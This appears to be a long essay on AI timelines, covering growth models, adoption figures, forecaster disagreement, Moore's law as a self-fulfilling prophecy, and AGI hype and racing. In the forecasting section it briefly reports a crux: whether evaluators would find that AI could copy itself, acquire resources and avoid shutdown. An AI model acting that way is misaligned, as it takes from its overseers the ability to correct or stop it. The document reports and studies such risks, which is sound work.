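Bottlenecks therefore restrain growth much less if workers can change jobs. How many could depends on which tasks remain. A laid-off accountant could probably learn to look after children within a year, but not to perform surgery. How long the rise in output takes matters just as much. A hundredfold rise over ten years would mean growth of almost 60% a year, well above Davidson's threshold, but the same rise over 30 years would keep growth below that threshold.

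Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because AI labour would itself be scarce at first. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the number of people working in the United States. The value of f is also unknown. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%, but warn against confidence in that number.

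Land, energy and minerals could also hold output back. In one of their simulations, Korinek and Suh give such fixed resources a 10% share of income, and growth eventually stops, though this could take a long time. At that share, a thousandfold increase in machines would only halve the output per machine. Fixed resources therefore give good reason to doubt that 18% growth could last forever, but less reason to doubt that it could start.

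Governments could create bottlenecks on purpose, for example by requiring a human doctor or judge to approve every decision. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be so great. They point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled both out from the 1780s until the country abandoned the bans in the 1840s. The example supports them less than they suggest, because industrialisation still took generations to spread. People could also use smuggled machines without an institution's permission, whereas AI that treats patients might need a hospital's approval.

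### What the figures show so far

Firms are adopting AI quickly by historical standards, though most still don't use it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census survey data showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half would be using it in under five years, but a firm can report using AI without having reorganised anything.

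Time spent using AI is more informative than the number of users. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, two years after the first products reached the mass market, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted by Second Thoughts, puts AI use at only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. By Todd's figure, people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI would be worth using on about 4.6% of tasks within ten years (0.199 × 0.23). The measures differ, and a worker who asks a chatbot for help hasn't automated the task. Still, adoption seems to be well ahead of what Acemoglu assumed.

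Companies' financial results lag behind their use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Managers' answers to a consultancy's survey are weak evidence of AI's effect on profits, but managers have little reason to understate the benefits of something they have paid for.

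Software should show the effects early, because programmers adopted AI quickly and few laws restrict them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. A 30% rise in releases is large for any industry, so these results are evidence of a bottleneck rather than of failure.

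Young workers may be feeling the effects first. In an August 2026 update to their Stanford "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Firms can stop hiring beginners without sacking anybody, so the gap could be an early sign of wider losses. It could also partly reflect other changes in the industries that employ many young programmers.

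Figures for the whole economy can't yet show much about AI's effect. The 2024 study of working hours assumed that AI saved about a quarter of the time people spent using it. If the same saving applied to the 5.7% of tasks at the end of 2025, output per hour would be about 1.4% higher than without AI. Spread over three years, that's less than half a percentage point a year, and American productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next. The true effect may also be smaller, because people don't always spend the time they save on more work.

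### Why both sides can claim the delay

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long delay between better AI and a changed economy, so weak national figures fit their view. They also fit the opposite view, because a very large change can start small. Suppose AI now adds 0.5% to output. That contribution could rise by half a percentage point every year, or it could double every year.

| Years from now | Steady rise | Yearly doubling |
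|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 4% |
| 6 | 3.5% | 32% |

After two years the difference is half a percentage point, too small to see in national statistics, but after six years it is obvious. Reorganising firms also spend money and staff time on changes whose benefits come later, so productivity might fall before it rises.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI isn't necessarily continuous with earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. The objection is sound, but gradual effects don't show that AI is different from electricity either.

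Merali's experiment also supports more than one reading. Experts graded the work on a scale from 0 to 7. On analytical tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5, and people with AI averaged about 4.3, however good their model was. The strongest models averaged more than 6 when they worked alone, so people made those models' work worse. Someone who expects slow change can point out that better models didn't improve people's results, because the way people worked hadn't changed. Someone who expects fast change can reply that a firm would get better work by taking the person out, and that competitors will eventually force it to. The tasks were short and self-contained, so the experiment can't show how often firms could do this safely.

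### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Unlike a new electric motor, a capable AI might be able to redesign the factory around it. Second Thoughts suggests two replies that people with early timelines might make to Narayanan and Kapoor. The first is that AI may adapt itself to a job, so employers don't have to restructure the job around it. The second is that a few quick adopters, such as start-ups or countries with little regulation, may outcompete everyone else.

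AI could probably connect old computer systems, write down procedures that exist only as habits, and train staff, but it would help less with licences, liability, labour contracts and buildings. Suppose a hospital needs 20 years to reorganise around AI, with 12 for software, records and training, and eight for trials, changes in the law and new equipment. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the whole change would take about nine years. That would be much faster than electrification but much slower than the change *AI 2027* describes.

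A track record also takes time to build. To be 95% sure that a system makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000, doctors have to see about 30,000 cases without a fatal mistake. A single hospital with 3,000 suitable patients a year would need ten years. A hundred such hospitals would need about five weeks, but they would all have to start using the system before anyone knew it was safe. The speed at which cautious industries adopt AI therefore depends partly on how much risk they are willing to share, which better technology does not determine.

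Some uses spread without any organisation having to change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions took most observers by surprise, while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had expected soon, had not happened. They conclude that nobody can work out a technology's social effects from the technology alone. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of either rapid or slow change.

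The forecast that change will take decades would look less likely if the delay between a new capability and its widespread use shrank with each generation of AI. It would also look less likely if firms built around AI took large shares of the market for accounting, insurance or legal work within a few years, or if established firms used AI agents to reorganise in months. Productivity growth above 5% a year for several years, in a country that already leads in technology and isn't recovering from a recession, would be very hard to reconcile with the forecast.

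Slow growth is evidence against predictions of explosive growth only once AI can do most of the work. If AI that could do nearly every office job had been on sale for ten years at a small fraction of a salary, and output per worker was still growing by 2% a year, predictions that it would quickly transform the economy would have been wrong. Explosive-growth models that assume robots can also replace manual workers would still be untested. The software industry could provide earlier evidence, since it faces few of the legal and physical obstacles that slow change in hospitals. If AI agents can soon run whole software projects and customers still get only 30% more software, other industries are unlikely to change faster.

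## Do the two sides disagree about evidence or about how technology progresses?

People who look at the same time horizons, research figures and adoption rates still disagree about whether AI will soon transform society. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the disagreement is really about how technology develops over long periods, a question older and more general than AI. If this is right, better measurements of AI won't end the dispute, and governments should consult historians and philosophers as well as computer scientists.

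### Two camps and four positions

Fisher and Severini ask only whether advanced AI would transform society, not whether it would be good or bad. They call people who expect a profound change transformationalists, and their opponents sceptics. Each camp has a strong and a weak form.

| Position | View | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | Transformation is inevitable | Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil |
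| Weak transformationalist | Transformation is likely but not certain | Nick Bostrom |
| Weak sceptic | Long-range forecasting is possible, but transformationalists use the wrong model | Theodore Modis |
| Strong sceptic | Nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead | Margaret Boden |

In 1983, Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, predicted a "Singularity", a point at which progress becomes so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. He was more certain that it would happen than about how it would happen. Ten years later he named three causes: ever faster progress, an intelligence explosion, and people's desire to get ahead of their rivals. Bostrom made a weaker claim in 2009. He thought such a change was likely if current trends continued and superintelligence was technically possible, but he didn't think either condition was guaranteed.

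Boden, a philosopher, thinks there are too many obstacles between current AI and AGI for long-range predictions to be worth much. Fisher and Severini consider Acemoglu's view similar to hers, because he deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

People in the same camp can disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. Erdil gives later dates than Kokotajlo, but his median for full automation is 2040, so both are weak transformationalists.

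### Three questions and three worlds

According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a position on AI's long-term effects has to answer three questions, openly or not, and science can't prove any of the answers.

One question is whether a machine can be intelligent, and whether people could tell if it was. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, would say that intelligence comes only from biological evolution. Others see no such barrier. Transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons, but speed may not be enough. An intelligent being also has to recognise which facts matter in a new situation without working through an endless list of rules, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem. Whether a machine is truly intelligent matters little for forecasts about jobs, though. If a program drafts contracts as well as a lawyer and costs less, law firms will probably use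 it whether or not it understands the contracts.

The two sides also differ over what period a forecast should cover. Kurzweil draws trends from the whole history of the universe, while Acemoglu looks ten years ahead. A long record doesn't make a forecast reliable. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

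The remaining question is whether progress will speed up. Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds, which differ in how quickly innovations appear compared with bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold innovation back:

- In the stagnation world, bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, and each new idea takes more time and effort than the last.
- In the steady-state world, they grow at the same rate. Problems get harder, but new ideas keep up.
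- In the singularity world, innovations grow faster than bottlenecks, and each one makes the next cheaper.

Researchers can partly measure which of these worlds we live in. Fisher and Severini cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, and treat it as evidence against the transformationalist view. If productivity falls at that rate, the world would have to double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of about 5.5% a year, to keep progress steady. Transformationalists expect AI to increase research effort faster than that.

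In the simple model of AI doing AI research on a fixed stock of chips, the three worlds correspond to a return to research below 1, equal to 1 and above 1. Estimates still fall on both sides of 1, but AI companies could help to narrow the range. Fisher and Severini therefore go too far when they say that science can't settle any of the three questions.

They also say that transformationalists have to believe technology will keep progressing exponentially. But exponential growth alone isn't enough for a transformation. An economy that grows by 2% a year is growing exponentially, and it takes 35 years to double. A transformation requires either a much higher growth rate or one that keeps rising.

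### Kurzweil, Modis and the internet

Kurzweil, an inventor, and Modis, a forecaster, have argued about the shape of progress since the 2000s, partly from the same data. Modis's early research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve. He thinks that new technologies keep replacing old ones and that each S-curve is steeper than the last, so technology as a whole grows exponentially. He calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns, traces it back to the Big Bang, and expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Modis argues that anything that grows under competition eventually reaches a limit. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Fisher and Severini report Kurzweil's reply that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves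 will take to level off.

Past data can't easily show which side is right. Suppose each new technology makes computers ten times as powerful before it levels off, and a new one arrives every ten years. Computers become a thousand times as powerful in the first 30 years, and do so again in the next 30. If the second three technologies instead take 20, 40 and 80 years, the second thousandfold gain takes 140 years. The data from the first 30 years would look the same in both cases.

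Modis's own record shows that S-curves can mislead too. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) announced that the internet's boom years were over. By his figures, 68% of people in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world were online. He did not expect significant growth in the rest of the world for a couple of decades. His curve levelled off at about 72%, but Fisher and Severini put current American use at around 92%.

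The forecast had already failed by 2012. Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014) cites International Telecommunication Union figures that show 81% of Americans and 35% of the world's population, or 2.5 billion people, were online by then. Even if every European was online, about a quarter of the people outside Europe and the United States were too, three times the share seven years earlier.

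Modis was right about the shape of the curve but wrong about its ceiling. Asymco found that internet use in nearly every country had followed something close to an S-curve. This is unsurprising, since internet use was measured as a percentage, which can't rise above 100. For the same reason, Modis's failed forecast doesn't support Kurzweil's exponential.

Fisher and Severini acknowledge that Modis called his forecast notional and not strictly scientific. They mainly object that he applies the same curve to all of human history, which has no obvious maximum. He therefore assumes the limit he is trying to prove, just as Kurzweil assumes there isn't one.

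### What happened when the two sides talked

If the two sides disagreed mainly because they had seen different evidence, they should agree more after sharing it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in two studies, but both focused on the risk of catastrophe rather than on whether AI would transform society, so they test Fisher and Severini's argument only indirectly.

The first study was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

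Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Experts and superforecasters were also closer on some short-term questions. Experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but it happened in 2025.

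The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people, who spent more time on the question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended or approved experts for this group.

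The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on AI, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Everyone debated online, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk and would usually be known by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts and developed a few in more depth.

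| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (forecast at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (forecast at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
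| AI causes extinction or another severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of how governments and the public were responding to AI, not anything the sceptics had said. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

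The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic and a concerned participant whose estimates were about 23 percentage points apart. The gap would widen to 30 points if METR found these abilities, because the concerned participant would become much more worried, and shrink to 19 if it didn't. Weighting each result by how likely it seemed gives an expected reduction of just over one point, or about 5%.

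The study doesn't show that the other 95% is philosophical. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprising results at once, and what happens by 2030 can reveal only so much about the rest of the century. The sceptics' low starting estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of finding evidence that would raise their estimate above 1%.

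The other forecasts show more clearly where the groups disagreed. Both expected AI to surpass people at nearly all cognitive work this century, but they disagreed about how quickly the world would change as a result. The highest probability any sceptic gave for 15% growth by 2070 was 11.2%, while the lowest any concerned participant gave was 15%.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. That fits Fisher and Severini's argument well. But Rosenberg's team chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the gap is probably wider than it would be among experts in general.

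Failure to agree isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Scholars can keep their views even after designing studies to settle a dispute, so a lack of agreement about AI doesn't show that evidence can't answer the question.

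### A believer and a doubter see the same results

Bayes' rule describes how a rational person should respond to evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(finding | claim is true) / P(finding | claim is false)

The old odds, called her prior, are what she believed before the finding. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the finding supports the claim.

Suppose two people disagree about whether current methods are enough to build AGI. The believer starts with odds of 4:1 in favour (80%), and the doubter starts with 1:20 (just under 5%). AI then passes a test, and both think this was five times more likely if current methods are enough than if they aren't. The believer's odds rise to 20:1 and the doubter's to 1:4. The table continues the example with two more findings of the same strength.

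| Findings so far | Believer | Doubter | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% | 75 |
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 75 |
| 2 | 99% | 56% | 43 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 86% | 14 |

After one finding, the two are as far apart as at the start, and an observer might think the evidence had made no difference. After three, the doubter thinks the claim is probably true. Two people with different priors therefore can't stay far apart for long if evidence keeps arriving and they agree about what it means.

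*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a related theorem by Robert Aumann, which says that rational people with the same priors can't disagree if their conclusions and their rationality are common knowledge among them. The paper notes that real people may not share the same priors, but in the example above they come to agree anyway.

The disagreement lasts only if the believer and the doubter disagree about what the findings indicate. The doubter could rationally think that AI companies train their models on problems very like the tests, so that a good score is only 1.2 times as likely if current methods are enough as it is if they aren't. Three findings would then move him from 5% to just 8%. Or he could rationally accept the factor of five but think that all three findings came from the same advance and should count as one, which would move him only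 to about 20%.

When asked how growth of 15% in a year would affect their estimates of catastrophe, ten participants in the 2023 study said it would raise them, eight said it would lower them and four said it would make no difference. Both camps were split. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was coming.

The groups also disagreed about whom to trust. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk. The concerned group would be much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates. For a typical pair of one concerned participant and one sceptic, learning what the researchers thought by 2030 would be expected to widen their disagreement by about 10%.

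People's beliefs about how technology progresses affect the debate mainly by shaping how they interpret results. Several sceptics in the study expected a long tail of tasks that AI couldn't do, as has happened with self-driving cars. People who expect this will conclude from a high test score that AI is good at tests, while those who think AI's abilities tend to improve together will conclude that it will soon be good at much else.

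Researchers can check these interpretations by looking at whether high scores on programming tests have usually led to similar success on real software projects within a year or two. If they have, the doubter's factor of 1.2 is too low, and if they haven't, the believer's factor of five is too high. The two sides therefore disagree about evidence and about how technology progresses, and more evidence can help resolve both disagreements.

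### Objections and replies

Forecasts have changed a lot in response to results, which is hard to explain if the dispute is mainly about philosophy. Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates, whichever definition of AGI they used. Forecasters on Metaculus had shortened their expected wait from about 50 years to about five. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are much closer together than they were in 2023. Fisher and Severini published their argument in January 2025, before most of the results that changed people's forecasts.

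The best reply is that people can move in the same direction and still disagree, as the believer and the doubter did after their first finding. Forecasters may also be following one another. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds, although Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants would mostly take such a change as a sign of new information. Fisher and Severini claim only that the debate can't be reduced to facts, which can be true even if forecasters respond to facts.

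A related objection is that researchers can test many of the claims behind a forecast one at a time, using data on time horizons, returns to research and adoption. Fisher and Severini could reply that these data describe today's AI, and that someone still has to judge whether the trends will continue up to AGI. Every forecast requires that judgment, but it is much easier to justify extending METR's trend by seven doublings than extending a law from the Big Bang to the 2040s.

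Sceptics make assumptions too. To expect slow change, they have to believe that new bottlenecks will keep appearing, or that AI will spread much as electricity did. Fisher and Severini criticise Modis for assumptions of this kind but still place the heavier burden of argument on transformationalists. They say anyone who thinks AGI is near has to defend three claims: that machine intelligence is possible and people could recognise it, that history follows much the same pattern over long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially.

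In their defence, sceptics need only one of these claims to be false. If the claims are independent and have probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, the chance that all three are true is only 36%. But many transformationalists don't need the claim about history. They expect AI to break with the past because no earlier technology could do research. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on historical continuity more than these transformationalists do. A strong sceptic who refuses to forecast has less to defend, but a government that follows this advice still has to decide how much to spend on preparation.

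Finally, modern forecasting models don't depend on a law of history. The AI Futures Project starts from measurements of AI, and Cunningham and colleagues leave open whether progress will accelerate. Fisher and Severini's examples are mostly older or less technical, such as Kurzweil's books, Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, and the 2023 book *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

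Fisher and Severini argue that the older ideas survive in more respectable forms. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on surveys of experts instead, but they suspect that many of those experts had absorbed the same ideas. They point out that only 31% of those invited responded, and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the survey's organizers ran. These are good reasons to distrust the survey, but they don't show what the respondents believed about history. AI Impacts has since surveyed a much broader group.

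A stronger reply is that a model can depend on an assumption about how technology progresses even if nobody calls it a law. For example, the AI Futures Project leaves users of its model to decide whether each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the last. If that choice largely determines the forecast date, Fisher and Severini are right that the forecast reflects a view of progress as much as a measurement. But a sceptic can change the setting to see how much the forecast depends on it.

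## Do predictions of AGI influence whether and when it arrives?

A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 might help to bring it about, whereas forecasting an asteroid's path doesn't change the path. Investors who believe the AGI forecast can pay for the data centres and researchers that AGI would need. But people who fear AGI may respond by trying to slow it down, and if they succeed, the forecast will be wrong.

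### How a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists have studied this effect in other technologies since the 1990s. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) follows expectations in a research project at the company Akzo, in the rise of membrane technology, and in the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Its central claim is that people turn promises into requirements. Suppose an engineer says that a new membrane could halve the cost of cleaning water. Her managers give her a budget, and the promise protects her project while it has no results. They also make the promise a target, so she has to deliver something she had only said was possible.

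This research became known as the sociology of expectations, and its scholars formed the Expectations Network in 2002. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is the editorial for a journal issue on the subject. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) recommends looking at the future instead of into it, which means asking what people do with a prediction now, such as raising money or coordinating their work, before asking whether it is true.

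Brown and Michael also warn that many confident predictions fail. One of their examples is transplanting animal organs into people, which researchers once promoted as a convenient answer to the donor shortage. Patients' immune systems could still reject the organs, and doctors worried that animal diseases would spread to people. Money and enthusiasm can support work on such problems but can't guarantee a solution.

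OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a promise of this kind. The company's staff have to treat the date as a deadline, though outsiders may read it as a forecast.

### Moore's law

The best-known prediction of this kind is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten years, from about 60 components to about 64,000. In a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, he said that his law had in one respect become "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to keep pace with it to remain competitive and so put in the effort.

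A shared curve is useful in an industry whose firms depend on one another. A company that makes chip-printing machines needs to know what its customers will want in three years, and those customers need to know what its machines will be able to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that the American chip industry used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology plans in the 1990s. Moore thought the curve had helped Japanese companies most, because once they saw that each generation of memory chip held four times as much as the last, they knew what to build next.

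Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, shows how competition then forced chipmakers to keep pace with it. Around 1980, American companies tried to use advanced methods in their 64K memory chips and ran into delays. In earlier years the whole industry would have waited for them, but Japanese companies had improved their older designs and reached the market almost two years ahead. By 1983 the Japanese companies had three quarters of the world market for the main type of memory chip.

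Moore's law can't have been self-fulfilling from the start. Moore told Fortune (2002) that it had not driven Intel in the early days, and that the company had only really pushed to keep up with it over the previous few generations of chips. He also told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his 1975 forecast. The trend therefore held for at least ten years before companies made it a target.

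Moore's law also stayed accurate partly because Moore revised it. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time from one year to about two, and Mollick found that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Over 20 years, that rate multiplies the number of components by about 600, compared with about a million for doubling every year.

The former chip-software executive Wally Rhines argues in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that the steady progress follows an ordinary learning curve, in which manufacturers become more efficient as they gain experience. If he is right, chips might have improved at much the same rate without Moore's prediction. Moore's law is also an unusual example, which MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* calls a "magnificent exception" because most innovators are bad at managing expectations.

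METR's time horizons are a closer parallel to Moore's law than AGI is. Like the number of components on a chip, a time horizon is a number that companies can try to improve every few months, whereas there is no agreed definition of AGI. But a company could lengthen its models' time horizons by training them on tasks like METR's, without making them much better at other work. The trend would then continue because companies were aiming for it, without bringing AGI any closer.

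### Money and people

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the four companies planned to increase their spending on data centres and other capital projects by 77%, from $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this is a bet on AGI, since data centres also run search engines, online shops and today's AI products.

OpenAI's fundraising is more closely tied to AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) reports that the company raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion, explicitly to fund AGI research. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Reports in The Business Times and Axios put its yearly revenue between $40 billion and $70 billion. Investors would therefore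 be paying 20 to 35 times its yearly revenue, which makes sense only if they expect that revenue to grow enormously.

How much sooner such spending could bring AGI depends on whether it increases once or grows faster permanently. Ajeya Cotra assumed that computing power would grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that doubled its spending once would reach any given amount of computing power about nine months sooner. If optimism permanently raised the growth rate from 1.8-fold to 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase in computing power would take seven and a half years instead of almost 12. Neither change would bring AGI much sooner if AGI needed an idea that nobody had thought of.

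Sarma and colleagues consider investment one of the better signals of AI's future, because investors risk their own money. But forecasts also influence investment. Suppose a fund buys shares in an AI company because well-known forecasters expect AGI by 2030, and those forecasters then cite the purchase as a reason to expect AGI even sooner. They are counting their own opinion as new evidence. The money still matters because it buys chips, but it doesn't show that the forecast was right.

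Predictions also influence where people work. According to the September 2026 paper on automating AI research, only thousands of people work on the most advanced systems, so a few hundred recruits could make a noticeable difference. The same predictions can drive people away. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone.

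### The belief that the winner takes all

Vernor Vinge counted rivalry among the causes of a Singularity. As Fisher and Severini explain, he thought the rewards of superintelligence would be so great that people would stop at nothing to be first. They add that this belief reinforces itself, because anyone who accepts it has a reason to join the race.

Suppose two companies each have a 50% chance of building AGI first. If only one speeds up, its chance rises to 90%. A company that thinks coming first is worth $1 trillion more than coming second should pay up to $400 billion for the extra 40 percentage points. If it thinks the difference is $50 billion, it should pay no more than $20 billion. If both speed up, each still has a 50% chance, but they have spent the money and AGI may arrive sooner. Their spending depends only on how much they believe coming first is worth, so they may race even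 if it brings no lasting advantage.

A company can sincerely fear advanced AI and still conclude that stopping alone would only give a competitor the lead. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The same reasoning applies to states. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project that President Trump endorsed, and the American military analysts who compare AGI to nuclear weapons. He argues that talk of an arms race justifies more investment and gives AI companies more influence over policy. In September 2026, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. But fear of a powerful technology can also lead rivals to negotiate.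 That same month, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on superintelligence.

### Is AGI only hype?

Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI an example of "deep hype". Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some uncertain time in the future, so nobody can easily show that the promise has failed, and money keeps coming in. Sam Altman's 2024 remark that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away fits this description. Two thousand days from then would be early 2030, and five thousand would be 2038.

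He thinks warnings can serve the same purpose as promises, because if AGI could either save humanity or destroy it, the people building it look like the most important people in the world. He also argues that venture capital rewards founders for exaggerating, because an investor who backs many risky companies needs only a few of them to become enormous.

According to Fisher and Severini, a 2024 paper by the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traces the optimism about AGI to a political ideology that is friendly to authoritarianism and to a new form of eugenics. This may help explain why some people want to build AGI instead of AI for narrower purposes, but it doesn't show whether they can build it or whether they are wrong about when it will work.

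Belsunces Gonçalves's argument has a weakness too. He first calls the feasibility of AGI controversial, but later says that AGI counts as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". He doesn't show that AGI is infeasible, and the progress of 2026 makes that harder to assume. His account of how expectations work doesn't need the claim. He thinks such fictions help bring new technologies into existence. If he is right, hype makes AGI more likely unless AGI is impossible.

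His point about promises that nobody can check applies to only some predictions. Many forecasts from 2024 and 2025 had deadlines of a year or two, and people have already scored them. He also says that AGI timelines often change with companies' need for funding, but he doesn't compare the dates of predictions with the dates of funding rounds. This claim would be much stronger if company leaders' forecasts regularly moved earlier just before their companies raised money, while forecasts from people with nothing to sell did not.

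### Exaggeration or sincere belief?

Suppose a chief executive would say "AGI is near" 95% of the time if her company's research pointed that way, and 80% of the time if it didn't, because the claim helps her raise money. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the research pointed that way should raise that estimate to only about 54% after hearing her say it.

It is more informative when people act against their own interests. Coxon apparently gave up money when he left Anthropic, so he probably meant what he said. A leader who tells investors, regulators and her own staff the same thing is also more believable than one who changes the message to suit the audience. Belsunces Gonçalves accuses Altman of changing his message, sometimes saying that life would go on much as before after AGI and sometimes promising investors huge returns. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI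 a 50% chance by 2028 as early as 2011, when there was far less money to be made from saying so. This suggests that he believed it, but a sincere prediction can still be wrong.

Sceptics have interests too. Yann LeCun has co-founded a company to develop an alternative to large language models. Academics who study hype benefit if there is a lot of it to study, and Belsunces Gonçalves's university hosted the first Hype Studies Conference in 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen says that some of the people who warn about AI are chief executives who want regulation to protect their companies from competition, though he would himself profit from lighter regulation. Nearly everyone who makes a forecast has some interest in the matter, so an interest alone can't be enough to refute one.

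### Warnings and pauses

A prediction can also make itself less likely to come true. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the industry needed to set a pace. Mark Zuckerberg, according to ETV Bharat, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

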